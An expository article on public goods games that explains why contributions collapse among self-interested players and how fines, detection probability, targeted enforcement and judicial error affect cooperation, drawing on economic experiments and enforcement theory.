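# Punishment and Incentives in Public Goods Games: How Cooperation Is Sustained Among Self-Interested Agents

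## The public goods game and why contributions collapse

Public goods, such as clean air or a stable climate, benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for them, so each member has a reason to let the others pay. A public goods game models this problem in the laboratory. Each player receives some tokens and privately decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including any who put nothing in. Taking an equal share after contributing little or nothing is called free riding, or defection.

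Researchers have run the game and similar ones since the 1970s, mostly with students playing for small sums. They want to know how much people give when nothing obliges them to, and which arrangements make them give more. Punishment is one such arrangement, because a large enough penalty can make contributing the better choice even for a self-interested agent, meaning a player that maximizes its own payoff and ignores what others earn. How large the penalty must be depends on the payoffs of the game without it.

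### The payoffs

Write $n$ for the number of players, $e$ for the tokens each one receives (the endowment), $c_i$ for what player $i$ contributes, and $r$ for the multiplier, the factor by which the pot grows. Player $i$ then earns

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

which is the tokens kept plus an equal share of the multiplied pot. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used this rule with students, and Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, use it with language models as the players. The fraction $r/n$ is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR: what one contributed token brings back to the person who contributed it.

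The game is a dilemma when $r$ lies between 1 and $n$. A player who contributes a token gets back only $r/n$ and so loses $1 - r/n$, but the group gains because the token becomes $r$ tokens. The group's total payoff is $ne + (r-1)C$, where $C$ is the total contributed, so it is largest when everyone contributes everything. The conflict disappears outside this range. If $r$ is below 1, the pot shrinks and nobody should contribute. If $r$ is above $n$, each token returns more than 1 to its owner, so even a selfish player contributes everything.

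Fehr and Gächter gave each of four players 20 tokens and used a multiplier of 1.6, which makes the MPCR 0.4. Several later experimenters kept these numbers. If all four players contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one withholds, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24, while the free rider also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44. Withholding gains the free rider 12 tokens, costs each of the others 8, and reduces the group's total from 128 to 116.

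The free rider does not need the others to be generous for this to work:

| Tokens the other three contribute in total | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 20 | 16 | 28 |
| 40 | 24 | 36 |
| 60 | 32 | 44 |

The difference is 12 in every row, because a player loses 0.6 on each of the 20 tokens contributed. Keeping all the tokens is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. When all four players keep their tokens, the group is in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing course alone, and each earns 20 instead of the 32 they would earn if everyone contributed everything.

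In a repeated game, a player might contribute now to keep the others contributing later. Selfish players lose this incentive when they know which round is last, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where participants were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Round ten is effectively a one-shot game, so selfish players contribute nothing. In round nine, they can foresee that nobody will contribute in round ten whatever happens now, so they have no reason to contribute in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, relies on strong assumptions: each player must be selfish, able to follow the argument, and confident that the others are selfish, can follow it, and expect the same of everyone else. It also requires a known last round, so it does not apply to repeated play with no fixed end.

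### What people do without punishment

The prediction for the ten-round game is zero contributions in every round, but people do not play that way. *Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, reports that total contributions in a simple one-shot game generally come to 40 to 60 percent of what the group could give. Some people give nothing, some give everything and others give an amount in between.

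Contributions fall as the game is repeated. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments in which free riding was the dominant strategy. Average contributions in the first rounds ran from 40 to 60 percent of the endowment, but in the last round 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Their own data, from 112 students, show the same decline. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds without punishment, players gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens over the whole game and 3.2 in the final round. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, the averages were 3.7 and 1.9, and three quarters of the players gave nothing at the end.

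In an experiment by Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott, which Ledyard describes, the group's payoff fell from about 50 percent of the maximum in the first round to 9 percent by the fifth, even though no player knew which round would be the last. This is evidence against the idea that contributions decline because players gradually work out the backward-induction argument or react to the approaching end.

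Contributions do not always collapse, though, and whether they do depends a lot on the MPCR. Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas ran ten-round games at two values of the MPCR, and Ledyard reprints their figures. At 0.3, contributions fell from 43 percent in the first round to 17 percent in the last. At 0.75 they barely moved, from 60 to 57 percent. Contributing nothing is the selfish choice in both games, but with 20 tokens it gains a player 14 in the low-return game and only 5 in the high-return one. At an MPCR of 0.3, groups of ten gave more than groups of four (33 against 19 percent), while at 0.75 group size made almost no difference. If a real group grows while its multiplier stays fixed, however, its MPCR falls with every new member.

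*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports still higher contributions from a much larger experiment, which recruited 7,100 people online and sampled 360 versions of the game, varying 14 features at once. Players who could not punish each other contributed 73 percent of their endowments on average. Some of these groups could chat, some games lasted a single round, and in some the tokens started out in the pot, so that free riding meant taking them out. Contributions may also have declined over the rounds, since the average covers all of them. Still, 73 percent is about twice what Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups gave, so it is reasonable to conclude that the steep decline is specific to anonymous, repeated games in which players cannot communicate and the private return on contributions is low.

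### Why contributions fall

The most common explanation starts from conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute if others do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured it directly with 140 students and the same four-player game. Each participant filled in a 21-row table, stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to contribute according to their table, so careless answers could cost them money. Of the participants, 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23 percent wrote zero in every row. Another 12 percent raised their contributions with the others' up to a point and then lowered them, and 10 percent fitted no pattern.

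Cooperation declines despite the many conditional cooperators because most of them only partly match what others give. Averaged over all players, the contribution tables come close to a straight line, with a player giving about 1 token plus 0.425 tokens for each token the others give on average. Suppose four identical players follow that line, start at 8 tokens (roughly where these groups began), and expect the others to give what they gave in the previous round. They give 4.4 tokens each in round two, 2.8 in round three and 2.1 in round four, and eventually settle near 1.7. The total falls even though none of them is a free rider, because each player aims to give somewhat less than the others.

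Real contributions fell more slowly than this, and Fischbacher and Gächter could explain why. They had the same students play ten rounds in reshuffled groups and paid them for guessing what the others would give. Each new guess put a weight of about 0.57 on the player's previous guess and 0.42 on what the others had just contributed, so guesses changed slowly. A simulation that combined this updating rule with the students' own tables closely tracked the actual decline. When the simulated players matched the others fully, contributions stayed where they had started. On this account, contributions would collapse even without free riders, though free riders speed up the decline.

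In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) question whether early contributions are deliberate. Players normally see both what others gave and what they themselves earned, so a disappointed cooperator and a confused beginner who slowly learns that giving loses money will behave alike. To separate the two kinds of information, the researchers ran nine-round games with 616 participants. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only others' contributions. The second decline was statistically indistinguishable from that of groups who saw neither. When players who could already see others' contributions were also shown their own earnings, contributions declined faster, by an additional 1.5 percentage points a round. This information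 should have made no difference to players who understood the payoff formula, because they could already calculate their earnings.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had each participant play one round with computers, where a contribution could not help anyone else. Before the main game, 82 percent still contributed something, and the average contribution was 8.2 of 20 tokens. Only 25 percent correctly answered that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what the others do.

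This is strong evidence that much of the early giving is error, but it does not rule out conditional cooperation. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an experiment by James Andreoni in which contributions recovered when the game restarted, which is odd if players had simply learned that giving does not pay. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked players about their motives, 40 percent chose either equal outcomes or the group's earnings. Players' willingness to match others' contributions may also decline with practice. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) argue that changing beliefs alone cannot account for the decline in contributions.

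The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If most players are conditional cooperators, restraining the few who give least may be enough to keep the rest contributing. If players are selfish and still learning, each will eventually discover the 12-token gain from contributing nothing, and the remedy has to cancel that gain for everyone.

A simpler game leaves less room for confusion. For *Homo cooperans* (2026), Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva, Peter Andre and Felix Chopra collected decisions from 101,123 people in 125 countries. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), two strangers from the same country each choose between 100 dollars and 70 dollars. If both choose 70, the researchers donate 400 dollars to the fight against global warming. A selfish player takes the 100 whatever the other does, and seeing this takes almost no arithmetic. Even so, 69 percent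 chose the 70. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (2025), a companion paper by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, reports that the share varied from 28 to 92 percent between countries.

On average, people guessed that 47 percent of others would cooperate, and they guessed too low in 124 of the 125 countries. Those who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate, because cooperating costs 30 dollars for certain but triggers the donation only if the other person cooperates too. Someone who believes the chance of that is 47 percent will cooperate only if a donated dollar is worth at least 16 cents to them. At the true rate of 69 percent, 11 cents would be enough. Pessimism therefore discourages people who would otherwise have cooperated. Telling a random group of respondents that most of the world regards climate change as a serious problem raised both their expectations and their cooperation.

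The game has only two players and no later rounds, and the benefit goes to the climate instead of the players, so it cannot show whether such goodwill would survive ten rounds of watching others free ride. Still, the results make it hard to attribute all cooperation to misunderstanding.

Remedies for the collapse change what a player earns by withholding contributions. Fellow players can pay to penalize those who withhold, as in the first punishment experiments, or a supervisor such as a leader or inspector can impose the penalties. Other schemes rely on transfers, such as rewards for contributors.

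## How large a penalty must be

A player in the running example gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20. For a self-interested player, a penalty removes the reason to free ride once its expected cost is at least that large. Suppose a supervisor notices each act of free riding with probability $q$, the detection probability, and then takes a fine $F$ from the free rider. Let $S$ be the total that the other players contribute. A player who contributes the whole endowment earns $\frac{r}{n}(e+S)$, while one who contributes nothing earns $e+\frac{r}{n}S$ and loses $qF$ on average. Contributing is at least as good when

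$$\frac{r}{n}(e+S) \;\ge\; e+\frac{r}{n}S-qF$$

$S$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the deterrence condition:

$$qF \;\ge\; e\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)$$

The expected fine must be at least the gain from withholding. Because this condition does not depend on $S$, a large enough fine makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do. In the example, $F$ must be at least 12 if the supervisor catches every free rider, 24 if it catches half of them and 48 if it catches a quarter. This assumes that players care only about their average payoff and that the supervisor never fines a contributor by mistake, since such mistakes raise the fine needed.

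### What a free rider can pay

A fine of 48 is impossible to collect in this game. A free rider among three full contributors earns 44, and even a supervisor who takes all of it one time in four imposes an average loss of only 11, one token short of the gain. No fine will then deter a selfish player. The limit is tighter still when the others contribute less, because the free rider has less to lose:

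| Tokens the other three contribute in total | Free rider's income | Lowest detection probability that can deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60% |
| 20 | 28 | 43% |
| 40 | 36 | 33% |
| 60 | 44 | 27% |

Starting cooperation in a group of free riders therefore requires a detection probability more than twice as high as maintaining it does. Larger fines would be possible if players could draw on savings from earlier rounds or paid a deposit in advance. A higher private return on contributions would also help, because it reduces the gain from withholding. At an MPCR of 0.75 that gain is only 5 tokens, so a fine of 20, which every free rider can pay, is enough at a detection probability of a quarter.

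The same limit appears in the economics of law enforcement. In their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set the fine at the harm done divided by the probability of detection, and note that people whose wealth is below that amount will be underdeterred. They base the fine on harm because people gain different amounts from breaking a rule, and some violations may produce more gain than harm. In the public goods game, withholding always costs the others more than it gains the free rider, so a fine that cancels the gain is enough.

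### Severe fines in place of frequent checks

Only the product $qF$ matters in the deterrence condition, so a supervisor can check half as often and double the fine without weakening deterrence. Catching offenders uses up police and court time, whereas a fine only transfers money and costs society almost nothing. Becker (1968) therefore concludes in *Crime and Punishment* that if offenders care only about the average loss, the cheapest policy is to push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the fine to compensate. Polinsky and Shavell add that the best fine under these assumptions is the offender's entire wealth, since nobody can pay more than they own.

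Few legal systems rely on rare, ruinous fines, and the theory helps explain why. If people dislike risk, such fines impose a heavy burden on those who still break the rule, and Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine is then generally below the maximum. People may also like risk, at least when facing losses. Becker noted that experienced judges thought certainty of punishment deterred more than severity, which in his model can be true only if offenders prefer risk.

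Raising the penalty $F$ can also lower the probability $q$ that it is imposed. Becker suggested that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and Polinsky and Shavell cite work arguing that offenders try harder to hide when they have more to lose. Mark Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), a report to the US National Institute of Justice, argues that random, delayed, severe punishment would work on perfectly rational offenders, but that many offenders are impulsive, short-sighted and badly informed. For the same total amount of punishment, Kleiman expects swift and predictable penalties to deter more in most cases.

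Objections based on impulsiveness apply more to real people than to the self-interested agents the theory assumes, but the limit on what a free rider can pay applies to both.

### Which shortfalls to fine

The simplest scheme is a flat fine on everyone who gives less than the full endowment. The supervisor needs to know only whether each player gave everything. But a player who gives 19 tokens pays the same fine as one who gives none, so a self-interested player who isn't going to give everything does best to give nothing. A player who keeps one token by mistake gains 0.6 and is fined 12.

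A fine per missing token avoids this. A charge just above 0.6 is enough to make every token worth contributing, and a player who contributes nothing then pays slightly over 12, about the same as under the flat fine. However, the supervisor now has to measure each contribution exactly. If it catches only a quarter of shortfalls, the charge must exceed 2.4 per token, and a player who contributes nothing would owe more than 48, which is again more than that player has.

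Both schemes require the supervisor to be ready to fine the whole group. Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, showed that it can be enough to fine whoever contributes least. In their game each of four players had 5 tokens. A token kept paid its owner 3 dollars, and a token contributed paid 2 dollars to every player. A group of free riders earned 15 dollars each from their tokens, and a group of full contributors 40. The fine on the lowest contributor, whose contribution is $g_z$, depended on the second-lowest contribution, $g_y$:

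$$P = 3\,(g_y-g_z)+3$$

The first term cancels the lowest contributor's gain over the second lowest, and the extra 3 dollars leaves that player slightly worse off. If several players tie for last, they all pay the penalty, unless everyone has contributed the full 5 tokens.

If nobody contributes, all four players tie for last and each pays a 3-dollar fine. A player who then contributes one token gives up 3 dollars, gets 2 back from the pot and avoids the fine, for a net gain of 2 dollars. The other three are still tied for last, so each of them also has a reason to contribute more. The same calculation holds at every level below 5 tokens. Once everyone gives 5, a player who drops to 4 gains 1 dollar but pays a 6-dollar fine, and a player who drops to zero gains 5 dollars but pays 18. Full contribution is therefore the only equilibrium.

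Penalizing only the lowest contributor can sustain cooperation across a whole group because each player escapes the fine by contributing more than someone else. Andreoni and Gee compare this to speeding, where a driver can avoid a ticket by being only the second-fastest on the road. As everyone tries to avoid being the lowest contributor, the lowest contribution rises until it can rise no further. The supervisor needs to know only the two lowest contributions, and the fines shrink as players' contributions get closer together.

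The experiment, with 192 participants in groups reshuffled every round, came close to the prediction. In ten rounds without fines, players gave an average of 1.56 of their 5 tokens. When the experimenters then introduced the fine, the average immediately rose to 4.57, and earnings rose from 23.82 to 37.28 dollars a round. Punishment costs were about a dollar per player. The instructions for the game with fines included a worked example of full contribution, but the instructions for the game without fines did not. Andreoni and Gee acknowledge this oversight, but in another experiment, 80 participants who saw such an example in the game without fines gave no more than usual.

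Making the fine depend on the size of the shortfall seems to matter. Andreoni and Gee describe an earlier experiment by Toshio Yamagishi in which the lowest contributor paid a penalty unrelated to how far behind they were. Contributions rose, but groups ended up better off only under some of the cost schemes. The "hired gun" was also a computer program that saw every contribution perfectly. Targeting the lowest contributor reduces the number of fines, but not the need for detection. In the running example, an equivalent rule would fine a lone free rider 21 tokens, well above the gain of 12. If the free rider were detected only a quarter of the time, however, the expected fine would be 5.25 tokens and free riding would be profitable again.

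### Starting cooperation on a limited budget

Supervisors often cannot punish everyone who breaks a rule. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman (2009) gives the example of Al and Bob, for whom obeying a rule costs 10 dollars and the penalty for breaking it is 15. The authorities can punish only one violation per round. If only Al breaks the rule, he is certain to be punished and would have done better to comply. If both break it, each has an even chance of punishment, so breaking the rule has an expected cost of 7.50 dollars, less than the cost of obeying. Mutual obedience and mutual violation are therefore both self-sustaining.

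The same is true of the public goods game if the supervisor can impose only one fine of 20 per round. A lone free rider gains 12 and loses 20, but if all four members free ride and the supervisor picks one at random, each loses only 5 on average. Deterring all four would then take a fine of 48, and each has only 20 tokens. If the group is already cooperating, a fine of just over 12 is enough to sustain cooperation, and the supervisor never has to collect it.

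Kleiman's solution is to announce an order of priority for penalties. If the authorities declare that they will penalize Al when both players break the rule, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible violator, so he complies too, and nobody pays a penalty. The same method works for four players or many more, since nobody wants to be the first person in the order who withholds.

This relies on every player trusting the others to reason correctly, but the supervisor can also proceed in stages. In work with Beau Kilmer, Kleiman calls this dynamic concentration. The authorities focus on a few offenders until they comply, then use the freed capacity to take on more. Kleiman cites the HOPE probation programme and a drug crackdown in High Point as signs that the idea is workable. People have to know about the threat, so police who use such strategies directly warn those concerned, as the systematic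 review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* describes.

A priority list helps only when punishments are scarce. If inspections are scarce instead, a supervisor who always inspects the first player has none left for the second, and the second player knows it. Concentrating inspections still helps somewhat. If the supervisor inspects one of four players at random each round, each player's chance of detection is a quarter, which is too low for any collectable fine to deter anyone. Announcing whom the supervisor will inspect secures at least that player's contribution. Polinsky and Shavell mention a similar proposal to audit only taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters.

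When only cooperators punish, starting cooperation can require much more punishment than sustaining it. *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment* (Johnson, 2015) simulates 200 players who differ in how strongly they are tempted to defect, from slightly below zero to 1. Each cooperator has a capacity $\pi$ to punish, and the total is shared equally among the defectors. With 190 cooperators and 10 defectors, each defector receives a penalty of $19\pi$, compared with about $0.05\pi$ when the numbers are reversed. Cooperation survived at almost every setting Johnson tried when all players began as cooperators, but it emerged only at much higher levels of punishment when all began as defectors.

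Johnson then changed who was liable. Under a "single file" rule, players are ordered from most to least willing to cooperate, and a defector faces punishment only if the player directly ahead is cooperating. This concentrates the whole capacity to punish on a few people, and as each starts cooperating, the next in line becomes liable. In about 12 percent of the settings Johnson examined, cooperation could be sustained, but this rule could not bring it about. Dividing the players into 20 groups of ten, and making each group liable once 80 percent of the group ahead cooperated, cut this to just over 3 percent. Both rules still worked over a wide range of settings when Johnson distorted the players' temptations and shuffled a quarter of the line.

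These simulated players follow a formula, and real people might resent being singled out. Johnson admits that agreeing on the order could be as hard as cooperating, and suggests using an objective measure, such as income per capita when the players are countries.

### Fines that are too small

For selfish players, a fine slightly below the threshold is worse than none. With perfect detection and a flat fine of 11, everyone in the running example still contributes nothing, and each player ends with 9 tokens instead of 20. With a fine of 13, everyone contributes, each earns 32 and nobody is fined. According to Kleiman's report, the total amount of punishment is generally small when penalties are very lenient or very severe, and greatest in between.

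Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, tested a weak fine and a strong one on 102 students, who played once in groups of three. A player gained 10 tokens by withholding all 20, and the fine for giving less than the full amount was either 4 or 14. When the experimenters imposed the rules, average contributions were 30 percent of the endowment without a fine, 38 percent with the fine of 4 and 93 percent with the fine of 14. The difference between 30 and 38 percent was not statistically significant.

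The weak fine worked much better when players had chosen it. Groups that voted for the fine of 4 contributed 64 percent, while groups that voted it down contributed 22 percent. Players who had voted no gave just as much once the fine passed, so a tendency of cooperative people to vote yes cannot explain the difference. Players expected much more from others who had voted for the fine, and those who expected more gave more, which fits the conditional cooperation described earlier. The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (2006), reaches the same conclusion. Such a vote gives a purely selfish player no reason to contribute, and because the game was played only once, it does not show how long the effect would last.

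Outside the laboratory, a small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who arrived late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late, and the other four served as a control group. Significantly more parents came late after the fine began, and lateness did not fall back when the centres dropped it.

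The deterrence condition can explain why a fine has no effect, but not why it increases the behaviour it punishes. For lateness to increase, the fine has to weaken something that was already holding parents back. This could be guilt at keeping a teacher waiting, which parents may feel less after paying. Gneezy and Rustichini point to the incomplete contract between parents and centres, which did not specify what would happen to latecomers. Parents who had feared a worse penalty could learn from the fine that lateness was cheap. This second explanation matters more here because it would also apply to a completely selfish player.

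The original study covered only ten centres, and its data consisted only of weekly averages for each. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) set out to provide more detailed records. Later evidence on the price explanation is mixed. In one public goods experiment, small fines raised cooperation only briefly when they were framed as a sign of what was good for the group, but the effect lasted when they were framed as a mere change in price. When a French city fined late parents, delays fell. The fine grew with the length of the delay and the parents' income, persistent offenders could lose their place, and the city had justified the rule by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The scheme differed from Haifa's in so many ways that it is impossible to tell whether the size of the penalty or the city's explanation changed the parents' behaviour.

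## Detecting free riders when observation is imperfect

So far the supervisor has sometimes missed a free rider but has never fined a contributor. Supervisors usually make both mistakes. For example, a payment may arrive late or go into the wrong account, so the supervisor fines a player who gave everything. The chance of this mistake is the false positive rate, $f$. The chance of missing a free rider is the false negative rate, $1-q$. Both are honest errors; a supervisor who lies for gain is a separate problem.

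A contributor now pays $fF$ on average and a free rider pays $qF$, so contributing is at least as good as free riding when

$$(q-f)F \;\ge\; e\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)$$

The right-hand side is still 12 in the running example. On the left-hand side, only the gap between the two rates matters, because a fine that falls equally on contributors and free riders gives nobody a reason to contribute.

Suppose a supervisor catches 80 percent of free riders and wrongly fines 10 percent of contributors. To deter free riding, the fine must be at least 12/0.7, or about 17 tokens. Once everyone contributes, only innocent players are fined, and each loses about 1.7 tokens a round on average. If the supervisor catches 50 percent and wrongly fines 40 percent, the fine rises to 120, and contributors would lose 48 tokens a round on average, more than the 32 they earn. No player has 120 tokens, so suppose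 the supervisor instead takes everything from each player it fines. Free riding is still more profitable, because a free rider among three contributors keeps 44 tokens half the time, for an average of 22, while a contributor keeps 32 tokens 60 percent of the time, for an average of 19.2.

### Why accuracy can matter more than severity

With the smallest fine that deters, each contributor's average loss to mistaken fines is

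$$fF=\frac{12f}{q-f}=\frac{12}{q/f-1}$$

This depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Full cooperation raises each player's earnings from 20 to 32, so if the fines leave the group, punishment is worth having only when $q$ is more than twice $f$. Checking half as often halves both rates, so the ratio stays the same. Becker's proposal to check less often and impose larger fines therefore costs contributors nothing extra, as long as free riders can pay.

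A stricter standard of evidence does change the ratio. If the supervisor fines only in near-certain cases, it might catch 50 percent of free riders and wrongly fine 1 percent of contributors. The fine rises to 24.5 tokens, but the average loss to a contributor falls from 1.7 tokens to 0.24. More free riders would escape, but the group is better off. However, players in a group of free riders have only 20 tokens each and cannot pay the fine, so this standard can maintain cooperation but cannot start it.

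An equal reduction in either error improves incentives by the same amount. Raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 or lowering $f$ from 0.1 to zero reduces the necessary fine from 17 to 15 tokens. But contributors still lose an average of 1.5 tokens a round to mistaken fines after the first change, and nothing after the second.

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, tested this with 390 economics students in Copenhagen. Groups of five played with an MPCR of 0.3, so keeping a token rather than contributing it gained its owner 0.7. A computer fined players either 0.8 or 0.6 for each token kept, and only the higher fine would deter a selfish player. The experimenters added errors at a rate of 25 or 50 percent. In one condition an error imposed the maximum fine regardless of the player's contribution, and in the other it cancelled the fine. Even the 25 percent error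 rate cut the effective fine from 0.8 to 0.6 per token, which was too low to deter a selfish player.

Both kinds of error reduced contributions by the same amount. Contributions fell most where errors made an adequate fine inadequate, but they also fell where the fine was already too small. Selfish players would have given nothing in that case with or without errors, so some players must have had other reasons to contribute.

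The students could then pay to exchange one kind of error for the other. They paid more to avoid false positives, and the amount matched the income they expected to save (the error rate times the maximum fine). Concern for fairness did not increase what they paid. Yet when the experimenters asked how other players would judge each error, 58 percent chose "unfair" or "very unfair" for a wrongful fine, and 45 percent did so for a free rider who escaped a fine.

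The equal effect on contributions may not hold everywhere. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) argue that wrongful punishment does more damage to deterrence when people dislike risk or feel losses more keenly than gains. According to Markussen and colleagues, false positives had a slightly stronger effect in Rizzolli and Stanca's experiment on stealing. Markussen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber in which a participant acted as the supervisor. Contributions there fell faster under false positives because supervisors who knew they might be wrong punished less often, which would not happen with a computer that fines mechanically.

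Evidence on the severity of punishment is also mixed. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe report that people tempted to take from others responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to raise cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. By contrast, in a speeding experiment cited by Markussen and colleagues, Gregory DeAngelo and Gary Charness found that severe, rare fines deterred more than mild, frequent ones with the same average cost.

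### Players who punish on doubtful evidence

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, found that noise made players less cautious about punishing, even though they could always decline to act on weak evidence. Their 192 students in Bonn played the running example for ten rounds in fixed groups. Each player saw a separate signal of what every other player had given. Depending on the group, the signal was correct 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time, and otherwise showed a random wrong number. Players also received 10 extra tokens a round, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target.

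Players used 12.8 percent of their opportunities to punish when signals about others' contributions were perfect, 17.5 percent when the signals were 90 percent accurate and 25.2 percent when they were 50 percent accurate. Individual punishments became slightly milder, but total spending on punishment rose by almost two thirds between perfect and 50 percent accuracy. Average contributions in the three conditions were 16.8, 16.4 and 11.3 tokens, respectively. At 50 percent accuracy, players who could punish earned 31.2 tokens a round, compared with 35.3 for players who had the same signals but could not punish. Players could have earned more if the whole group had ignored the signals.

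The small error rate also did harm, though contribution levels don't show it. With perfect signals, groups captured 42 percent of the possible gains from cooperation in the first five rounds and 69 percent in the last five, as punishment deterred free riding and became less necessary. When signals were 90 percent accurate, they captured 48 percent and then 44 percent. Free riders raised their contributions after being punished and high contributors lowered theirs. Grechenig and colleagues detected no difference in these reactions between noise levels, even though contributors knew that a punishment based on a noisy signal might be an honest mistake.

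Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to pay off, so *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) used fifty. Its 339 participants played in groups of three, each choosing to contribute either all 20 tokens or none, with a marginal per capita return of 0.5. In the noisy version, the public record had a 10 percent chance of showing a contributor as a non-contributor, but it always showed free riders correctly. Each token spent on punishment cost the target 3 tokens when punishment was regular and 6 when it was strong.

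| | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, noisy record | Earnings, noisy record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Regular punishment | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| Strong punishment | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

Harsher punishment raised earnings when the record of contributions was accurate. When the record was noisy, players earned about 3 tokens less with regular punishment than with no punishment, a difference that was significant in the regressions but not in a simpler comparison of groups. Strong punishment brought earnings back to roughly the no-punishment level.

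The deterrence condition helps explain the difference. Withholding gained a player 10 tokens, so with these error rates a player with a bad record had to lose at least 11. The average loss was about 6.7 under regular punishment and 10 under strong punishment. The regular punishers could together have taken up to 30 tokens, but they imposed penalties too small to deter withholding and kept paying for them through all fifty rounds. Punishment used up 5.8 tokens per player each round, while the extra contributions it produced were worth only 2.8.

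Uncertainty about the punishment itself can have similar effects. In the experiments reported in *The cost of noise* (2021), each punishment did a random amount of damage, and players contributed less and punished others more, including cooperators.

One possible remedy is to let a single player do all the punishing. If three players each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a contributor for a free rider, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single punisher. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared peer punishment with punishment by one player. Groups behaved much the same under both when information was perfect or extremely noisy. With intermediate noise, peer punishment escalated and greatly reduced earnings. Giving one player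 the power to punish eliminated the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation, so the benefit came from less wasteful punishment.

### When defection passes for cooperation

Mistakes that favour free riders do much less damage than mistakes that harm contributors. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) shows this with a model in which pairs of players are drawn at random from a very large population. One player, the donor, can pay $c$ to give the other a benefit $b$, pay $\alpha$ to impose a loss $\beta$ on them, or do nothing. Each player has a public reputation, good or bad, which depends on how they last acted as a donor. A donor who refuses to help someone with a good reputation should get a bad one, but others recognise the refusal only with probability $q$ and otherwise mistake it for help. Separately, any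 donor receives the wrong reputation with probability $\mu$.

If players simply refuse to help those with bad reputations, a good reputation is worth $b$. If they punish them as well, it is worth $b+\beta$. No single player gains by abandoning the first norm when $(1-2\mu)qb>c$. For the second norm the condition becomes

$$(1-2\mu)\,q\,(b+\beta)>c$$

and a good reputation must also be worth enough to justify the cost of punishing, $(1-2\mu)(b+\beta)>\alpha$.

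Suppose $c=1$, $b=1.5$, $\alpha=1.2$ and $\beta=3$, and $\mu$ is close to zero. Refusing to help then sustains cooperation only if players notice at least 67 percent of defections. With punishment, 22 percent is enough. Punishment also reduces payoffs very little, because defectors who escape notice keep their good reputations and cooperators almost never lose theirs. If players notice half of all defections, they earn nearly 0.5 per encounter, as much as they would with perfect detection.

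If people instead notice every defection but assign the wrong reputation a quarter of the time, the product $(1-2\mu)q$ is still 0.5, so punishment again makes cooperation stable. But a quarter of the population is in bad standing at any moment, and the average payoff is $0.75\times0.5-0.25\times4.2$, or about $-0.68$. Everyone would be better off if nobody helped or punished. Earlier models included only this symmetric kind of error, which is why costly punishment had little benefit in them.

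Murase suggests that a society might deliberately treat doubtful cases as good and punish clearly bad ones severely. That policy matches the strict standard of evidence in the public goods game, but the model's assumptions favor it more than conditions in most real groups would. In the model, everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation, and players can always impose the full loss.

### Paying for observation

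Better observation takes effort from whoever checks the contributions, while the whole group benefits from the deterrence, so a self-interested player would rather leave the checking to others. Monitoring is therefore itself a public good. Fines could fund it, but they raise little money when enforcement deters free riding, and none from a free rider who can leave and return under another name.

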